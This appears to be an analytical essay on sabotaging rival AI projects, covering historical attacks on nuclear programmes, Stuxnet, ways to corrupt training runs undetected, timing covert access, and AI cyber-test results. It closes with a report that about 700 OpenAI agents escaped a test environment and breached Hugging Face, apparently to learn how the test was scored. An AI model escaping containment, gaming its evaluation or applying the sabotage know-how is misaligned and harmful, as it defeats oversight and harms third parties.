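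Their more practical proposals are weaker. Developers could write respect for other countries' sovereignty into the documents that define how their models should behave. Congress could demand more say over first strikes and covert action, and the Pentagon could stop hiding AI-derived weapons programmes from most of the legislators who oversee it. Each measure would make it slightly harder or more embarrassing to break a promise. But a new rule about AI-derived weapons might also make Beijing think that the United States was close to acquiring them.

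The leader could best reassure the follower by making abuse impossible, for example by building only AI systems that refused to help with it, or weapons that could fire only after an enemy attack. But the follower would have to verify that these limits worked and that the leader had no secret systems without them, which is as hard to prove as the absence of a hidden data centre.

Patell and Guest conclude that a leader will find it hard to demonstrate restraint to a follower that is sure the leader will gain a decisive advantage and wants to use it. A less certain follower is easier to reassure. Suppose it thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that such an advantage is possible, a 60 per cent chance that the leader would get it, and an 80 per cent chance that the leader would abuse it. With V_B at 100, its expected loss from waiting is 24, which is more than the 20 it would lose by attacking,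 so it attacks. If diplomacy and new laws reduce its estimate of the chance of abuse to 50 per cent, the expected loss falls to 15 and it waits. If the follower expects to catch up, the leader's promise of restraint may not have to last for ever.

However, a leader could keep this promise and still attack its rival's AI project. Restraint, as Patell and Guest define it, rules out threatening another country's survival, but sabotage that only kept the follower from building AGI would not necessarily threaten its survival. If Burdette and Demelash are right about monopolies, a follower should worry most about this kind of attack, and the leader would need to promise separately not to carry it out.

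## What have sabotage and air strikes achieved in the past?

A government trying to estimate q, the chance that an attack would stop its rival, has no earlier attack on a frontier AI project to learn from. The closest evidence comes from attacks on nuclear programmes and, since March 2026, on a few commercial data centres. For each attack, the useful facts are how much damage it did, how long a delay it caused, whether the victim knew who was responsible, and how the victim responded.

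### Vemork

The Vemork plant in occupied Norway was Germany's main source of heavy water, which German physicists wanted for their reactors. Britain first tried to attack it in November 1942, but two gliders crashed and the Germans executed the surviving commandos. In February 1943 a small team of British-trained Norwegians got into the basement, blew up the cells that concentrated the heavy water and escaped. They destroyed about 500 kilograms of heavy water, and nobody died. The team wore British uniforms to protect local people from German reprisals, which meant the Germans knew who had sent them.

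The Germans repaired the plant within a few months and guarded it more heavily. In November 1943 more than 100 American bombers attacked it. The bombs killed about 20 Norwegian civilians and mostly missed the heavy-water cells, but the raid convinced the Germans that they could not protect the plant. They gave up production there and tried to ship the remaining heavy water to Germany. In February 1944 Norwegian saboteurs sank the ferry carrying it, killing 18 people.

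The commandos damaged the heavy-water cells more than the bombers did, but the bombing had a more lasting effect because it changed the Germans' plans. The attacks left German reactor experiments short of heavy water, but they could not delay a German bomb by much because Germany was no longer seriously trying to build one.

### Osirak

In June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a French-built reactor near Baghdad that was almost ready to start. The raid killed ten Iraqis and a French engineer. Israel announced the attack, and the UN Security Council unanimously condemned it. Iraq was at war with Iran and did not retaliate, and France never rebuilt the reactor.

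By the first three measures this attack was very successful, but Iraq's response makes it look much worse. In *Revisiting Osirak* (2011), Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer argues that the reactor was poorly suited to making plutonium for weapons, and that French technicians and international inspectors would have been watching it. Before the raid, Iraqi scientists were exploring ways to build a bomb but had no firm order to build one. Afterwards, Saddam Hussein set up a secret uranium enrichment programme with far more money and staff. Enrichment was slower and harder than using a reactor, and the programme was badly run, but she judges that ten years later Iraq was close to being able to build a weapon. The 1991 Gulf War and the inspections that followed ended the programme.

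Defenders of the raid reply that Saddam already wanted a bomb and might have found a way to use the reactor. Nobody can rule that out. But after Israel destroyed a project that outsiders could watch, Iraq replaced it with a larger, secret programme. The growth of that programme, which surprised inspectors in 1991, is well documented.

### What Stuxnet did at Natanz

The Natanz plant in Iran enriches uranium by spinning uranium hexafluoride gas at high speed in centrifuges to separate the lighter uranium needed for reactors and bombs. In 2009 its centrifuges were a crude model, the IR-1. Iran linked them in groups of 164, called cascades, and 18 cascades made up a module.

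*The technopolitics of cybersecurity* (Aanonsen, 2025) describes how the United States came to attack the plant with malware. President George W. Bush disliked the two options he had, supporting an Israeli air strike or continuing negotiations that might fail. The military offered him a cyber operation as a third option. The United States and Israel spent years developing the malware now known as Stuxnet and testing it in simulations.

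Natanz had no connection to the internet, so somebody had to carry the malware in on a removable drive, perhaps unknowingly. The malware then looked for the equipment that controlled the speed of the centrifuges. *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?* (Albright, Brannan and Walrond, 2010) describes the better-understood version of the attack. For 15 minutes the malware drove the centrifuges towards the highest speed their rotors could bear. It let the plant run normally for about 27 days, then slowed the centrifuges for 50 minutes, and later began again. It turned off the warnings, and the operators saw recordings of normal readings from weeks before. According to Aanonsen, the managers blamed human error.

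Ralph Langner, a German security expert who analysed the code, wrote at the end of 2010 that its designers had built it to damage the plant gradually. Up to ten per cent of IR-1 centrifuges broke each year anyway, so a moderate increase could pass for bad workmanship. The attackers accepted less damage so that the Iranians would take longer to understand what was happening.

An earlier version of Stuxnet was even more limited, closing valves in only six of a module's 18 cascades, according to *Basic Attack Strategy of Stuxnet 0.5 rev. 1* (2013) by the Institute for Science and International Security, a Washington think tank that studies nuclear programmes. The institute suggests that this could have damaged many centrifuges without making the operators suspicious.

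### How many centrifuges did it break?

Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) visited Natanz regularly, so the public record of what happened there is unusually good. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2010) recorded that by the end of January 2010 Iran had disconnected centrifuges in 11 of the 18 cascades of the second module. Albright and colleagues estimated that Iran had replaced about 1,000 machines. Natanz had 8,692 centrifuges installed in November 2009, and at the ordinary failure rate of ten per cent a year it would have taken about 14 months to lose 1,000 of them.

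The IAEA did not report how many machines had broken or why. Albright and colleagues could not confirm that Natanz used the types of motor controller that Stuxnet looked for, because Iran had never told the inspectors which types it had. They relied instead on close matches between speeds in the code and those of the IR-1. They also considered whether the second module contained badly made machines. The number of its cascades enriching uranium had already fallen from 12 in June 2009 to six in November. But bad workmanship would not explain why the machines ran for so long before failing. In November 2010 President Mahmoud Ahmadinejad admitted that software had caused problems in "a limited number of our centrifuges", which makes Stuxnet the most likely explanation for at least some of the damage.

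The attackers who wrote Stuxnet must have known more about the plant than the IAEA's inspectors did, because the information in the agency's reports would not have been enough to write it.

### What happened to the plant's output?

Iran produced enriched uranium faster during the suspected attack than before it. Production rose from 86 to 117 kilograms a month while the second module was losing its centrifuges, according to calculations in *Supplement to Iran's Gas Centrifuge Program* (Albright and Walrond, 2010). These rates are based on Iran's own estimates, but the IAEA's stocktaking in November 2009 had found that the previous year's estimates were close to accurate.

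The table gives the weight of enriched uranium hexafluoride. The last column divides production by the number of centrifuges in use. In every row but the last, that number is from the end of the period or soon after.

| Period | Production (kg a month) | Centrifuges in use | Production per centrifuge (g a month) |
|---|---|---|---|
| August to October 2009 | 86 | 3,936 | 22 |
| November 2009 to January 2010 | 117 | 3,772 | 31 |
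| February to April 2010 | 120 | 3,936 | 30 |
| May to July 2010 | 116 | 3,772 | 31 |
| August to October 2010 | 133 | 4,816 | 28 |
| Year to autumn 2011 | about 150 | 5,860 | 26 |

In mid-November 2010 the whole plant stopped enriching for up to a week. Albright, Stricker and Walrond (2010), in *IAEA Iran Safeguards Report*, wondered whether Stuxnet was responsible. Alternatively, Iran may have stopped the plant to remove the malware. The interruption hardly shows in the production totals. Daily Alert's *The IAEA Report* quotes the agency's figure of 471 kilograms between 18 October 2010 and 5 February 2011, which is about 130 kilograms a month.

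Without the attack, Iran might have produced more. In November 2009 the second module had 12 cascades that were ready to run but receiving no gas. If Iran had fed gas to all of them from February to October 2010, and they had worked as well as the others, they would have added about 550 kilograms, or four and a half months' production at that year's rate. This rough estimate assumes that Stuxnet was the only reason those cascades were idle, which probably exaggerates its effect. But it leaves out any delay in starting the third module, which Iran had installed but not yet used.

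Stuxnet may also have worn out machines that it did not break. Albright and Walrond (2011), in *Performance of the IR-1 Centrifuge at Natanz*, found that by 2011 Iran needed 5,860 centrifuges to produce what about 4,820 would have produced a year earlier. They thought that running at the wrong speeds might have shortened the machines' lives, though ageing and poor manufacturing could also explain the drop in output. Sanctions had also left Iran short of a special steel for making new centrifuges, which made the thousand broken machines harder to replace.

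### The dispute over its effect

Early estimates of the delay were much larger than any delay in these figures. The security company Kaspersky Lab suggested five years or more. American officials claimed 18 months to two years, according to the essay *Stuxnet*. The Institute for Science and International Security was more cautious. Dawn reported that, in a February 2011 analysis, the institute called the effect significant and thought the attack had "rattled the Iranians", but accepted that they had continued to stockpile enriched uranium.

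Barzashka (*Are Cyber-Weapons Effective?*, 2013) went further and called the evidence that Stuxnet had any impact "circumstantial and inconclusive". She argued that it may even have helped Iran, because it made the Iranians more careful about protecting their sites. It also led the rest of the world to believe that the programme had suffered a major setback, so Iran could progress quietly (summarised in Infosecurity Magazine's *Did Stuxnet help rather than hinder Iran’s nuclear program?*). In terms of the attack condition, the attack lowered q for any later attempt, and exaggerated reports of its success made other governments underestimate p.

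In *Stuxnet and the Limits of Cyber Warfare*, the political scientist Jon Lindsay argued that Stuxnet demanded resources that few states have and only slightly increased the power of the stronger side (Lindsay, 2013). He therefore rejected the common view that Stuxnet proved the internet gives weak states a cheap way to hurt strong ones, and argued that it showed the opposite. The Cato Institute quotes him as saying that Stuxnet produced, at best, "only a temporary slow-down in the enrichment rate itself." *What Is the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance?* also uses a cost-benefit analysis of Stuxnet to dispute the idea that attackers have the advantage in cyberspace.

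A delay of a few months fits the IAEA's figures much better than one of two years or more. Barzashka is right that the total never fell, but a plant can grow and still be behind where it would have been. By early 2013 the plant was making enriched uranium at almost three times the 2009 rate, according to the Bipartisan Policy Center.

The best defence of Stuxnet is that it may have helped to persuade Israel not to bomb Natanz. If it did, it may have prevented a war and given diplomats time to reach the interim agreement of November 2013. Aanonsen notes that several scholars see cyber operations as this kind of substitute for military force. The claim about Stuxnet is plausible, but we can't test it with production figures.

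### Exposure and retaliation

Stuxnet spread beyond Natanz, apparently because of a programming error, and a Belarusian security company discovered it in June 2010. *Stuxnet And Its Hidden Lessons On the Ethics Of Cyberweapons* (Singer, 2015) recounts how Langner's team then worked out that Natanz was the target. In 2012 the journalist David Sanger published an account based on interviews with American officials who had taken part. Neither the United States nor Israel has formally admitted responsibility. The operation stayed secret long enough for the attack to work, but Iran later learned whom to blame.

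Iran built up its own cyber forces, and in 2012 hackers whom American officials linked to Iran wiped tens of thousands of computers at Saudi Aramco, the state oil company. Once Stuxnet was exposed, other states could also study its code. Albright and colleagues worried in 2010 that somebody might use a modified version against power grids in the United States.

Sabotage at Natanz continued by other means. In April 2021 a blackout hit the plant. Zero Day's *Sabotage at Iranian Nuclear Plant Was Likely Meant to Permanently Damage Centrifuges* explains that engineers can quickly restore electricity, but centrifuges can shake themselves apart if they lose both main and backup power while spinning. Within days Iran began enriching uranium to 60 per cent, much closer than before to the 90 per cent suitable for weapons.

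### Corrupting the calculations

Similar malware predates Stuxnet. In April 2026 the security company SentinelOne published research on fast16, a program from 2005 that alters the results of software for high-precision calculations. It also spreads between computers because, according to the researchers, the attackers wanted "equivalent inaccurate calculations across an entire facility" (The Hacker News, 2026). An engineer who repeated a calculation on a colleague's computer would then get the same wrong answer and might trust it.

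The code shows what fast16 was for, but not how many calculations it spoiled or whether it delayed anything. Its origin is also uncertain. SecurityWeek's *Pre-Stuxnet Sabotage Malware ‘Fast16’ Linked to US-Iran Cyber Tensions* reports evidence that the United States may have developed it. Schneier on Security's *Fast16 Malware* (2026) goes further, calling it probably American and stating that the attackers used it against Iran. Reversemode (2026), a technical analysis, considers an Iranian target plausible, partly because Iranian scientists had publicly mentioned using the relevant type of simulation software. This is suggestive, but engineers in many other countries use the same software.

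### The bombing of Iran in 2025

In June 2025 Israel bombed Iran's nuclear and military sites and killed more than a dozen of its nuclear scientists. On 22 June the United States dropped 14 of its heaviest conventional bombs on Natanz and on Fordow, a second enrichment plant, built inside a mountain. It also fired cruise missiles from a submarine at a third site, Isfahan.

President Trump said that the strikes had "obliterated" Iran's enrichment sites. A leaked early assessment by the US Defense Intelligence Agency estimated that they had delayed the nuclear program by a few months, while the Pentagon later estimated one to two years. Rafael Grossi, the head of the IAEA, thought Iran could be enriching some uranium again within months. These estimates differ partly because they measure different things. A state can get a few cascades of centrifuges running long before it has rebuilt its enrichment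 industry, and a few may be enough for a bomb if it already has a stock of highly enriched uranium.

Iran had such a stock, about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent. The IAEA estimated that this would be enough for around ten weapons if enriched further. Iran fired missiles at Israel and at an American base in Qatar, then suspended cooperation with the IAEA. In November 2025 the agency still could not verify where the uranium was. The strikes had wrecked most of the known machines, but they had also deprived the attackers of their best source of information about what remained. At the end of February 2026, eight months after the first strikes, the United States and Israel went to war with Iran again, this time with wider aims.

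### Drones over data centres

Iran attacked Amazon's data centres in March 2026, during that second war. Drones hit two sites in the United Arab Emirates, and another strike damaged a third in Bahrain. Amazon reported structural damage, power cuts and water damage from putting out fires. It warned that recovery would take a long time and advised customers to move their work to other regions.

Nobody doubted who was responsible. The strikes show that cheap weapons can disable an expensive building for a long time, but a customer with copies of its data elsewhere can resume work well before the repairs are finished. At both Amazon and Natanz, the damage to the site is therefore a separate question from the delay to the people using it.

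### What did the attackers gain, and at what price?

| Attack | Main damage | Delay | Did the victim know who did it? | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vemork, 1943–44 | Heavy-water cells and stock | A few months at first, then the end of production there | Yes | Repairs and more guards, then an attempt to move the stock |
| Osirak, 1981 | The whole reactor | Permanent for the reactor | Yes | A larger, secret enrichment programme |
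| Stuxnet, 2009–10 | About 1,000 centrifuges | Probably a few months | Not at first | New machines, tighter security and stronger cyber forces |
| Iran, 2025 | Most known enrichment capacity | A few months to two years, depending on the estimate | Yes | Missiles and an end to most inspections |
| Amazon data centres, 2026 | Three sites | Prolonged for the sites, shorter for customers who could move | Yes | Customers advised to move their work |

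The most damaging attacks were carried out openly. Stuxnet's designers had to limit its damage to keep it hidden, so they gained less time but faced milder consequences.

A short delay is worth much less than the attack condition implies, because the condition counts a successful attack as preventing the whole loss. In the earlier example of a permanent gap, L was 100 and the follower valued each year at 0.9 of the one before. Delaying that loss by D years saves only

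100 × (1 − 0.9ᴰ)

A one-year delay has a benefit of 10, and a two-year delay has a benefit of 19. An open attack with a downside of 20 is therefore worthwhile only if it gains more than about two years, even when it is certain to work and the rival would otherwise be certain to succeed. A deniable attack with a downside of 2 needs to gain only about ten weeks. By this reasoning, Stuxnet could have been worthwhile even though its effect was small, while the 2025 strikes needed a delay near the top of the published range.

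The evidence that attacks push programmes into hiding is strong for Iraq but more complicated for Iran. According to the IAEA's 2010 report, Iran said it chose the Fordow site for an enrichment plant in the second half of 2007, from an area set aside for "passive defence contingency shelters". Other sources told the agency that design work had begun in 2006. Both dates are well before Iran knew about Stuxnet, so Stuxnet can't have prompted the plant. Fear of an air strike is a better explanation, which suggests that a threat may be enough to make a state hide its work. Iran had also concealed Natanz until outsiders discovered it. The 2025 strikes clearly added a reason for Iran to keep inspectors out.

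Syria is a counterexample. Israel bombed a reactor there in 2007 and said nothing in public, which made it easier for Syria to deny that the reactor had existed and to avoid retaliating. Syria is not known to have tried again. It had relied heavily on North Korean help, while Iraq and Iran had thousands of their own scientists who could restart the work. An attack is more likely to end a programme that depends on something its owner can't replace.

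None of these victims had nuclear weapons when they were attacked, so the cases are weak evidence of how a nuclear power would respond. The cases also include only attacks that became public. The early version of Stuxnet became active more than five years before researchers established what it did, and fast16 was made 21 years before the research on it appeared. If a saboteur succeeds completely, the victim may blame its suppliers or its own engineers, and historians will record a project that failed for technical reasons. The published cases may therefore understate what covert sabotage can do. But covert attacks that achieved nothing are just as easy to miss, so nobody can tell from these cases how often covert attacks work.

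## What could cyber sabotage do to an AI project, and for how long?

Iran could not quickly replace the thousand centrifuges that Stuxnet destroyed at its Natanz enrichment project, but most of what an AI project produces is data, which its owner can copy. Some attacks would therefore do an AI project less harm than Stuxnet did Iran's. Others, such as leaking a model, would do irreversible harm.

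There is no known case of sabotage at a frontier AI project, so the damage estimates below are based on how developers train models. There is better evidence on how skilled attackers have become, because governments test this skill and companies report real intrusions.

### What an attacker could damage

| Effect | How visible is it? | How long might repair take? | Do backups and spare sites help? |
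|---|---|---|---|
| Stopping compute or its power supply | Obvious, though it may look like a fault | Hours or days, but months if the attack wrecks equipment | Yes, both |
| Corrupting a training run or its results | Possibly hidden for months | As long as the corruption went unnoticed, plus the search for it | Only copies older than the corruption |
| Destroying model weights | Obvious | Hours with a clean copy, months without one | Yes, if the attacker can't reach the backups |
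| Leaking model weights | Possibly never noticed | No repair is possible | No, and every extra copy is another one to steal |
| Undermining trust in the project's systems | The victim knows that something is wrong, but not how much | Weeks or months of checking | Partly, if the victim can tell which copies are clean |

Large training runs break down often even when nobody attacks them. Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes a run on 16,384 chips that was unexpectedly interrupted 419 times in 54 days, or about once every three hours. Developers therefore save copies of the unfinished model, called checkpoints, and restart from the latest one. An attack that shuts down the computers delays the project until the machines are running again, plus a few hours to redo lost work. Engineers can usually restore software within days, but they may wait many months for a new electrical transformer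 or a large cooling unit.

Suppose a project has four equal sites and an attack disables one for 12 weeks. If the engineers can spread the work over the other three, they lose a quarter of their computing for that time, equivalent to three weeks' work. They lose less if they take over chips that normally serve customers. But if the disabled site holds all the chips for the training run, they lose the full 12 weeks.

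An attacker who corrupts the training data, the software or the test results can do more damage before anyone notices. The malware fast16, which falsified engineering calculations, suggests that somebody had thought of doing this to other kinds of research by 2005. AI researchers expect many of their experiments to fail, so a disappointing result may not make them suspicious. Suppose that corruption begins on day 20 of a 90-day run and the developers discover it on day 80. They lose about 60 days of work if they have a checkpoint from day 19, but all 80 if they keep only the last 30 days of checkpoints. A spare site doesn't help if it uses the same corrupted data.

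Falsified test results could set a project back even further, because a laboratory might abandon a good method and never return to it. However, the attacker would need to know the project very well to predict this, and would have to keep each change small enough to pass for an ordinary failure. The attacker might never learn whether the operation had worked.

If an attacker deletes a model's weights, the developer can restore them from an offline copy. If the attacker leaks them, rivals can catch up, but the developer's work doesn't slow down because it still has its researchers and its methods for building the next model. Each additional backup protects the developer against deletion but gives a thief another target.

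A laboratory that discovers an intruder has to find out what the intruder changed. It may have to rebuild machines, recheck its data and repeat experiments, so a small attack, or even a convincing rumour of one, could cause a long stoppage. Developers who use AI to write code must also check that code if they stop trusting the model. Attackers already tamper with such tools. Hindustan Times' *Threat actors using AI to mount cyberattacks, often without human help* describes a campaign against cryptocurrency companies in which suspected North Korean hackers altered the settings of an AI coding assistant so that starting it installed a back door.

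### Could repeated attacks use up the leader's lead?

Suppose that the leader is 17 weeks ahead. The follower's first operation costs the leader six weeks, and each later one costs half as much as the one before, because the leader closes the gaps it finds and gets better at recovering. The total delay is

6 + 3 + 1.5 + 0.75 + … = 6 / (1 − 0.5) = 12 weeks

However many operations the follower carries out, the leader stays at least five weeks ahead.

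In practice the follower would gain less, because operations take time to prepare. If the leader is 20 weeks from AGI and the follower can attack every ten weeks, starting now, it can carry out only four operations before the leader finishes. Together these delay the leader by 11.25 weeks, so the leader reaches AGI after about 31 weeks and the follower after 37.

The result depends most on how quickly the operations lose their effect.

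| Effect of each operation compared with the one before | Total delay |
|---|---|
| 50% | 12 weeks |
| 65% | 17 weeks |
| 75% | 24 weeks |
| 100% | 18 weeks after three operations, with no upper limit |

If each operation is at least 65 per cent as damaging as the last, the follower can eventually erase the lead. The damage might decline this slowly if the attacks exploit different weaknesses, or if each one makes the leader check everything again. At the original rate of decline, the first operation would have to delay the leader by at least 8.5 weeks for the follower to erase the lead.

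A lasting loss of speed could also reverse the result. If distrust makes the leader work 20 per cent more slowly, a project that would have taken another 52 weeks takes 65. Those 13 extra weeks are more than the entire series of attacks could add. If the follower also steals the weights, the theft might save it the remaining five weeks.

The example also favours the follower by assuming that the leader never retaliates and that the follower continues its own work at full speed. Its lead of 17 weeks, or about four months, is at the short end of current estimates. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that the open-weight models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. If the overall American lead is six to nine months, each Chinese operation would have to be at least 77 per cent as damaging as the one before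 to erase even a six-month lead.

Sabotage can be worthwhile even if it doesn't change who wins. A follower might need only ten weeks to protect its nuclear command systems or finish negotiating a treaty. In the example, it could gain that time with three operations.

### When should a state use a hidden way in?

A follower with secret access to a rival's computers has to decide whether to use it now or save it. Axelrod and Iliev (2014) analyse this choice in *Timing of cyber conflict*. In their model, the stakes are how much the attacker would gain by using the access at a given time. The attacker knows the present stakes but only the odds of future ones. Stealth, S, is the probability that the access will still work next year if the attacker uses it now, and persistence, P, is the same probability if the attacker doesn't use it.

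The best policy is to set a threshold, T, and use the access whenever the stakes reach it. With a low threshold, the attacker uses the access often but may waste it on something minor. With a high one, the victim may repair the flaw before anything important happens. The value of the access under a given threshold is

V = πG / [1 − wP + πw(P − S)]

where π is the chance that the stakes reach the threshold in a given year, G is the average gain when they do, and w is the value of next year's gains relative to this year's.

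Axelrod and Iliev illustrate this with a die. Each year the stakes are equally likely to be 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 or 6, w is 0.9, and using the access halves its chance of surviving, so S is half of P. Suppose P is 0.8 and the attacker waits for a 3 or higher. Then π is two-thirds, G is 4.5, and the access is worth 3 / 0.52, or 5.77, which is the highest value any threshold gives.

| Persistence | Stealth | Best threshold | Value of the access |
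|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.5 | 4 | 7.69 |
| 0.8 | 0.4 | 3 | 5.77 |
| 0.6 | 0.3 | 2 | 4.87 |
| 0.1 | 0.05 | 1 | 3.66 |

An attacker whose access will last can wait for a serious crisis, but one whose access is about to disappear should use it at once, even if the stakes are low. Greater stealth, unlike greater persistence, favors using the access sooner. If persistence (P) stays at 0.8 and stealth (S) rises from 0.1 to 0.8, the best threshold for the stakes falls from 3 to 1, because the attacker can probably use the access again.

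The best time to attack also depends on the range of possible stakes. AGI might matter far more than any ordinary dispute, so suppose the six faces of the die are worth 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32. With P at 0.8 and S at 0.4, the attacker should now wait for at least the fourth face instead of the third.

Axelrod and Iliev think Stuxnet fits their rule, since it had low persistence and good stealth, and the stakes were high. Their example of a mistake is China's halt to rare-earth exports in 2010, during a quarrel with Japan over a detained fishing captain. Japan released him within three days, but Japan and other countries then invested in supplies from outside China. In a minor dispute, China had used up a form of pressure that might have lasted for years.

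A follower may attack sooner if it expects its rival's defences to improve. When Axelrod and Iliev wrote, a hidden flaw could last a long time. They cite a finding that other people independently rediscovered only 3 to 5 per cent of the flaws found in two popular web browsers over three years. They predicted that if more people searched for flaws, flaws would not last as long and attackers would use their access sooner. AI now does much of this searching, so a follower that would once have saved its access until the stakes reached 4 may now use it when they are only 1.

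In a race to AGI, the stakes also tend to rise as the leader gets closer, which gives the follower a reason to wait. Suppose the follower can use its access to the leader's systems only once, the stakes grow by 15 per cent a month, and the access has a 90 per cent chance of surviving each month. Waiting a month multiplies the expected gain by 0.9 × 1.15, or 1.035, so the follower should wait. If better defences reduce the chance of survival to 80 per cent, the multiplier falls to 0.92 and the follower should attack now. A laboratory that announces in advance that it will move to a more secure site could therefore prompt an attack, so it would be wiser to announce the move afterwards.

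The follower may hesitate to sabotage the leader because it often uses the same access for spying, and could lose its best source on how close the leader is to AGI. The model does not include this risk. The die example also leaves out retaliation, although Axelrod and Iliev say that G should include losses as well as gains. They treat the victim as passive, but a leader that has worked out the follower's threshold might conceal how high the stakes are.

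They warn potential victims not to judge their vulnerability by what happens in quiet times. By this reasoning, the absence of known sabotage at AI laboratories doesn't show that rivals lack access to them, because a rival with good access might be waiting to use it.

### How skilled are AI attackers?

In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete an AISI test that simulated an attack on a small, weakly defended company network. AISI then spent five months building a much harder test, Zero Energy, with help from a security company and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC). The new test represented a company doing sensitive commercial research. AISI predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.

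AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported on 1 December that both OpenAI models gained control of the research network in every completed run, without human help. Both found their own route through original security research, as AISI had not planted one. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts, and its median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168.

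Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) explains that the test was easier than a real attack in several ways. The network had automatic protection, but no person or AI was responding to the intrusion. AISI had turned off the models' safeguards, and one standard Windows defence was disabled for technical reasons. A mistake in the network's setup also gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended. The NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, Peter Haigh, said the result did not prove that AI could reliably break into any hardened organisation or evade a capable security team.

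But AISI called the result "a floor, not a ceiling", according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). Haigh thought it possible, and perhaps likely, that the newest models could break into some British companies' networks on their own. He expects open-weight models to have similar skills in 2027.

The models had to take control of a network, a clear goal that they could tell they had reached. To corrupt a training run without anyone noticing, a saboteur would also have to understand the project well and spend a long time inside it. The result is therefore better evidence about an attacker's chance of stopping a project or stealing from it than about its chance of quietly spoiling one.

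Evidence from real attacks supports this distinction. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (16 November 2026) describes attackers moving from simple prompts to groups of AI agents that work with little supervision. For the first time, Google found attackers using AI to discover flaws and exploit them with no person involved. One system compared popular web software before and after each security update, worked out what the update had fixed, and attacked sites that had not installed it. According to Information Age's *Google uncovers AI hacks with no human input*, Google had reported in May only that AI helped an attacker find a flaw and write the code to exploit it.

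Google judges that the new tools behind these attacks "trade stealth for velocity", leaving traces that defenders can spot (Help Net Security's *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits*, 2026). The attacks mostly use stolen passwords and known flaws. This suits criminals who attack hundreds of organisations at once, but not a state that wants to stay inside one laboratory for months. Google expects sophisticated, fully autonomous attacks to appear within three to six months and to become stealthier (Infosecurity Magazine's *Fully Autonomous Agentic Attacks Are Three Months Away, Google Warns*). Google has a commercial interest in this warning because it sells security products, including AI-based defences it promoted alongside the report. But it did find one group linked to China building its own automated attack system, probably for espionage.

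### How well protected are the laboratories?

In 2024 RAND published *Securing AI Model Weights*, which defines five security levels by the attackers that each should stop.

| Level | Attackers it should stop |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professionals looking for easy targets |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders |
| SL4 | Routine operations by the most capable state agencies |
| SL5 | Those agencies' highest-priority operations |

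If a government believed that a rival was about to reach AGI, it would presumably make attacking that rival's project one of its highest priorities. The project would then need SL5 security.

No leading laboratory is publicly known to have reached that level. The ASL-3 security standard that Anthropic adopted in May 2025 was not meant to stop state programmes that specifically targeted the company, which puts it at roughly SL3. Laboratories may have improved their security since then without saying so, but the testers who got into Anthropic's Slack in 2026 went through other companies' software, which a laboratory can't fully control. Much less is publicly known about security at Chinese laboratories.

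RAND's security levels measure protection against theft of model weights, so they are only a rough guide to how well a laboratory could withstand sabotage. A laboratory could protect its weights perfectly from theft and still depend on a vulnerable power company.

Strong security also slows research, since staff need permission for more things and can use fewer convenient tools. If it slowed a project with 52 weeks left by 10 per cent, the project would finish almost six weeks late, which is about as long as the first successful operation delayed the leader in the earlier example. A company under commercial pressure might reasonably prefer to risk sabotage, even if its government would not.

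### Could better defences leave only missiles?

A leader in AI can use its best model to look for flaws in its own systems before anyone else has a model that good. It can then fix them, watch its network for unusual behaviour, and check its training code line by line. If it does this well enough, a follower will no longer be able to get in unnoticed, and could stop the project only by attacking the data centres openly, for example with missiles.

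The AISI test offers some support for this argument. GPT-6 Astra solved one network in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol, a generation older, never solved it. A defender that used the newer model to find and close routes into its network might be safe from an attacker who had only the older one. *The AI hacking apocalypse is not inevitable* (Johnson, 2026) reports that many security experts think established security methods can control most of the threat from AI. Ciaran Martin, a former head of the NCSC, rejected a warning by Anthropic's chief executive that a swarm of agents might take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months. Martin objected that the warning did not explain how such a swarm would survive online or escape the police. A saboteur who needs months inside a laboratory also has to keep their access and avoid being caught.

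There is also evidence against the argument. Finding a flaw protects nobody until someone fixes it, and attackers can now study each published fix to learn where to look. One study cited by Axelrod and Iliev found that about 30 per cent of known flaws remained unpatched after a month. Haigh now tells organisations to fix them within hours, which many will find difficult. Google counted 22 previously unknown flaws that attackers were exploiting in August 2026, compared with a monthly average of eight in 2025. Using AI to patch software also doesn't remove the threat from an employee who is secretly working for a foreign government.

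AISI's test can't settle the question, because it gave a frontier model to the attacker but not the defender. The follower might also use the leader's own technology. Google describes a trade in stolen access to AI models, though a model sold to the public would normally refuse to help with an advanced attack.

AI seems more likely to prevent some kinds of sabotage than all of them. Corrupting a training run may become impossible first, because the attacker has to stay undetected for a long time in the systems that the leader guards most closely. Disruption through a supplier, a power company or an insider will probably remain possible for longer. A follower that can no longer break into the laboratory's systems would still have options short of a missile strike, though they would be cruder and easier to notice.

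If good defences did make covert sabotage impossible, most followers would have no attack worth making, and only a desperate government would turn to missiles. An open attack is so much worse for the attacker than a deniable one that, in the earlier example of a permanent gap, it had to gain more than two years to be worthwhile. The danger is greater just before the defences are ready, when a follower with access can see that it will soon lose that access.

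### Who attacked Hugging Face?

In July 2026, attackers broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for developers around the world, including many Chinese ones. The company disclosed the breach on 16 July. Four days later, OpenAI found that the attackers were probably its own AI agents.

The agents had been undergoing a test of their hacking skills. Khaama Press' *Autonomous Cyberattacks* reports that they escaped from the test environment and got into parts of Hugging Face's systems through exposed credentials and software flaws. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, investigated the incident and reported in August that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them had joined the attack. METR concluded that the attack seemed mainly intended to find out how the test was scored. In November, California sued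 OpenAI, accusing it of having inadequate safeguards and misleading the public about safety. OpenAI rejected the allegations.

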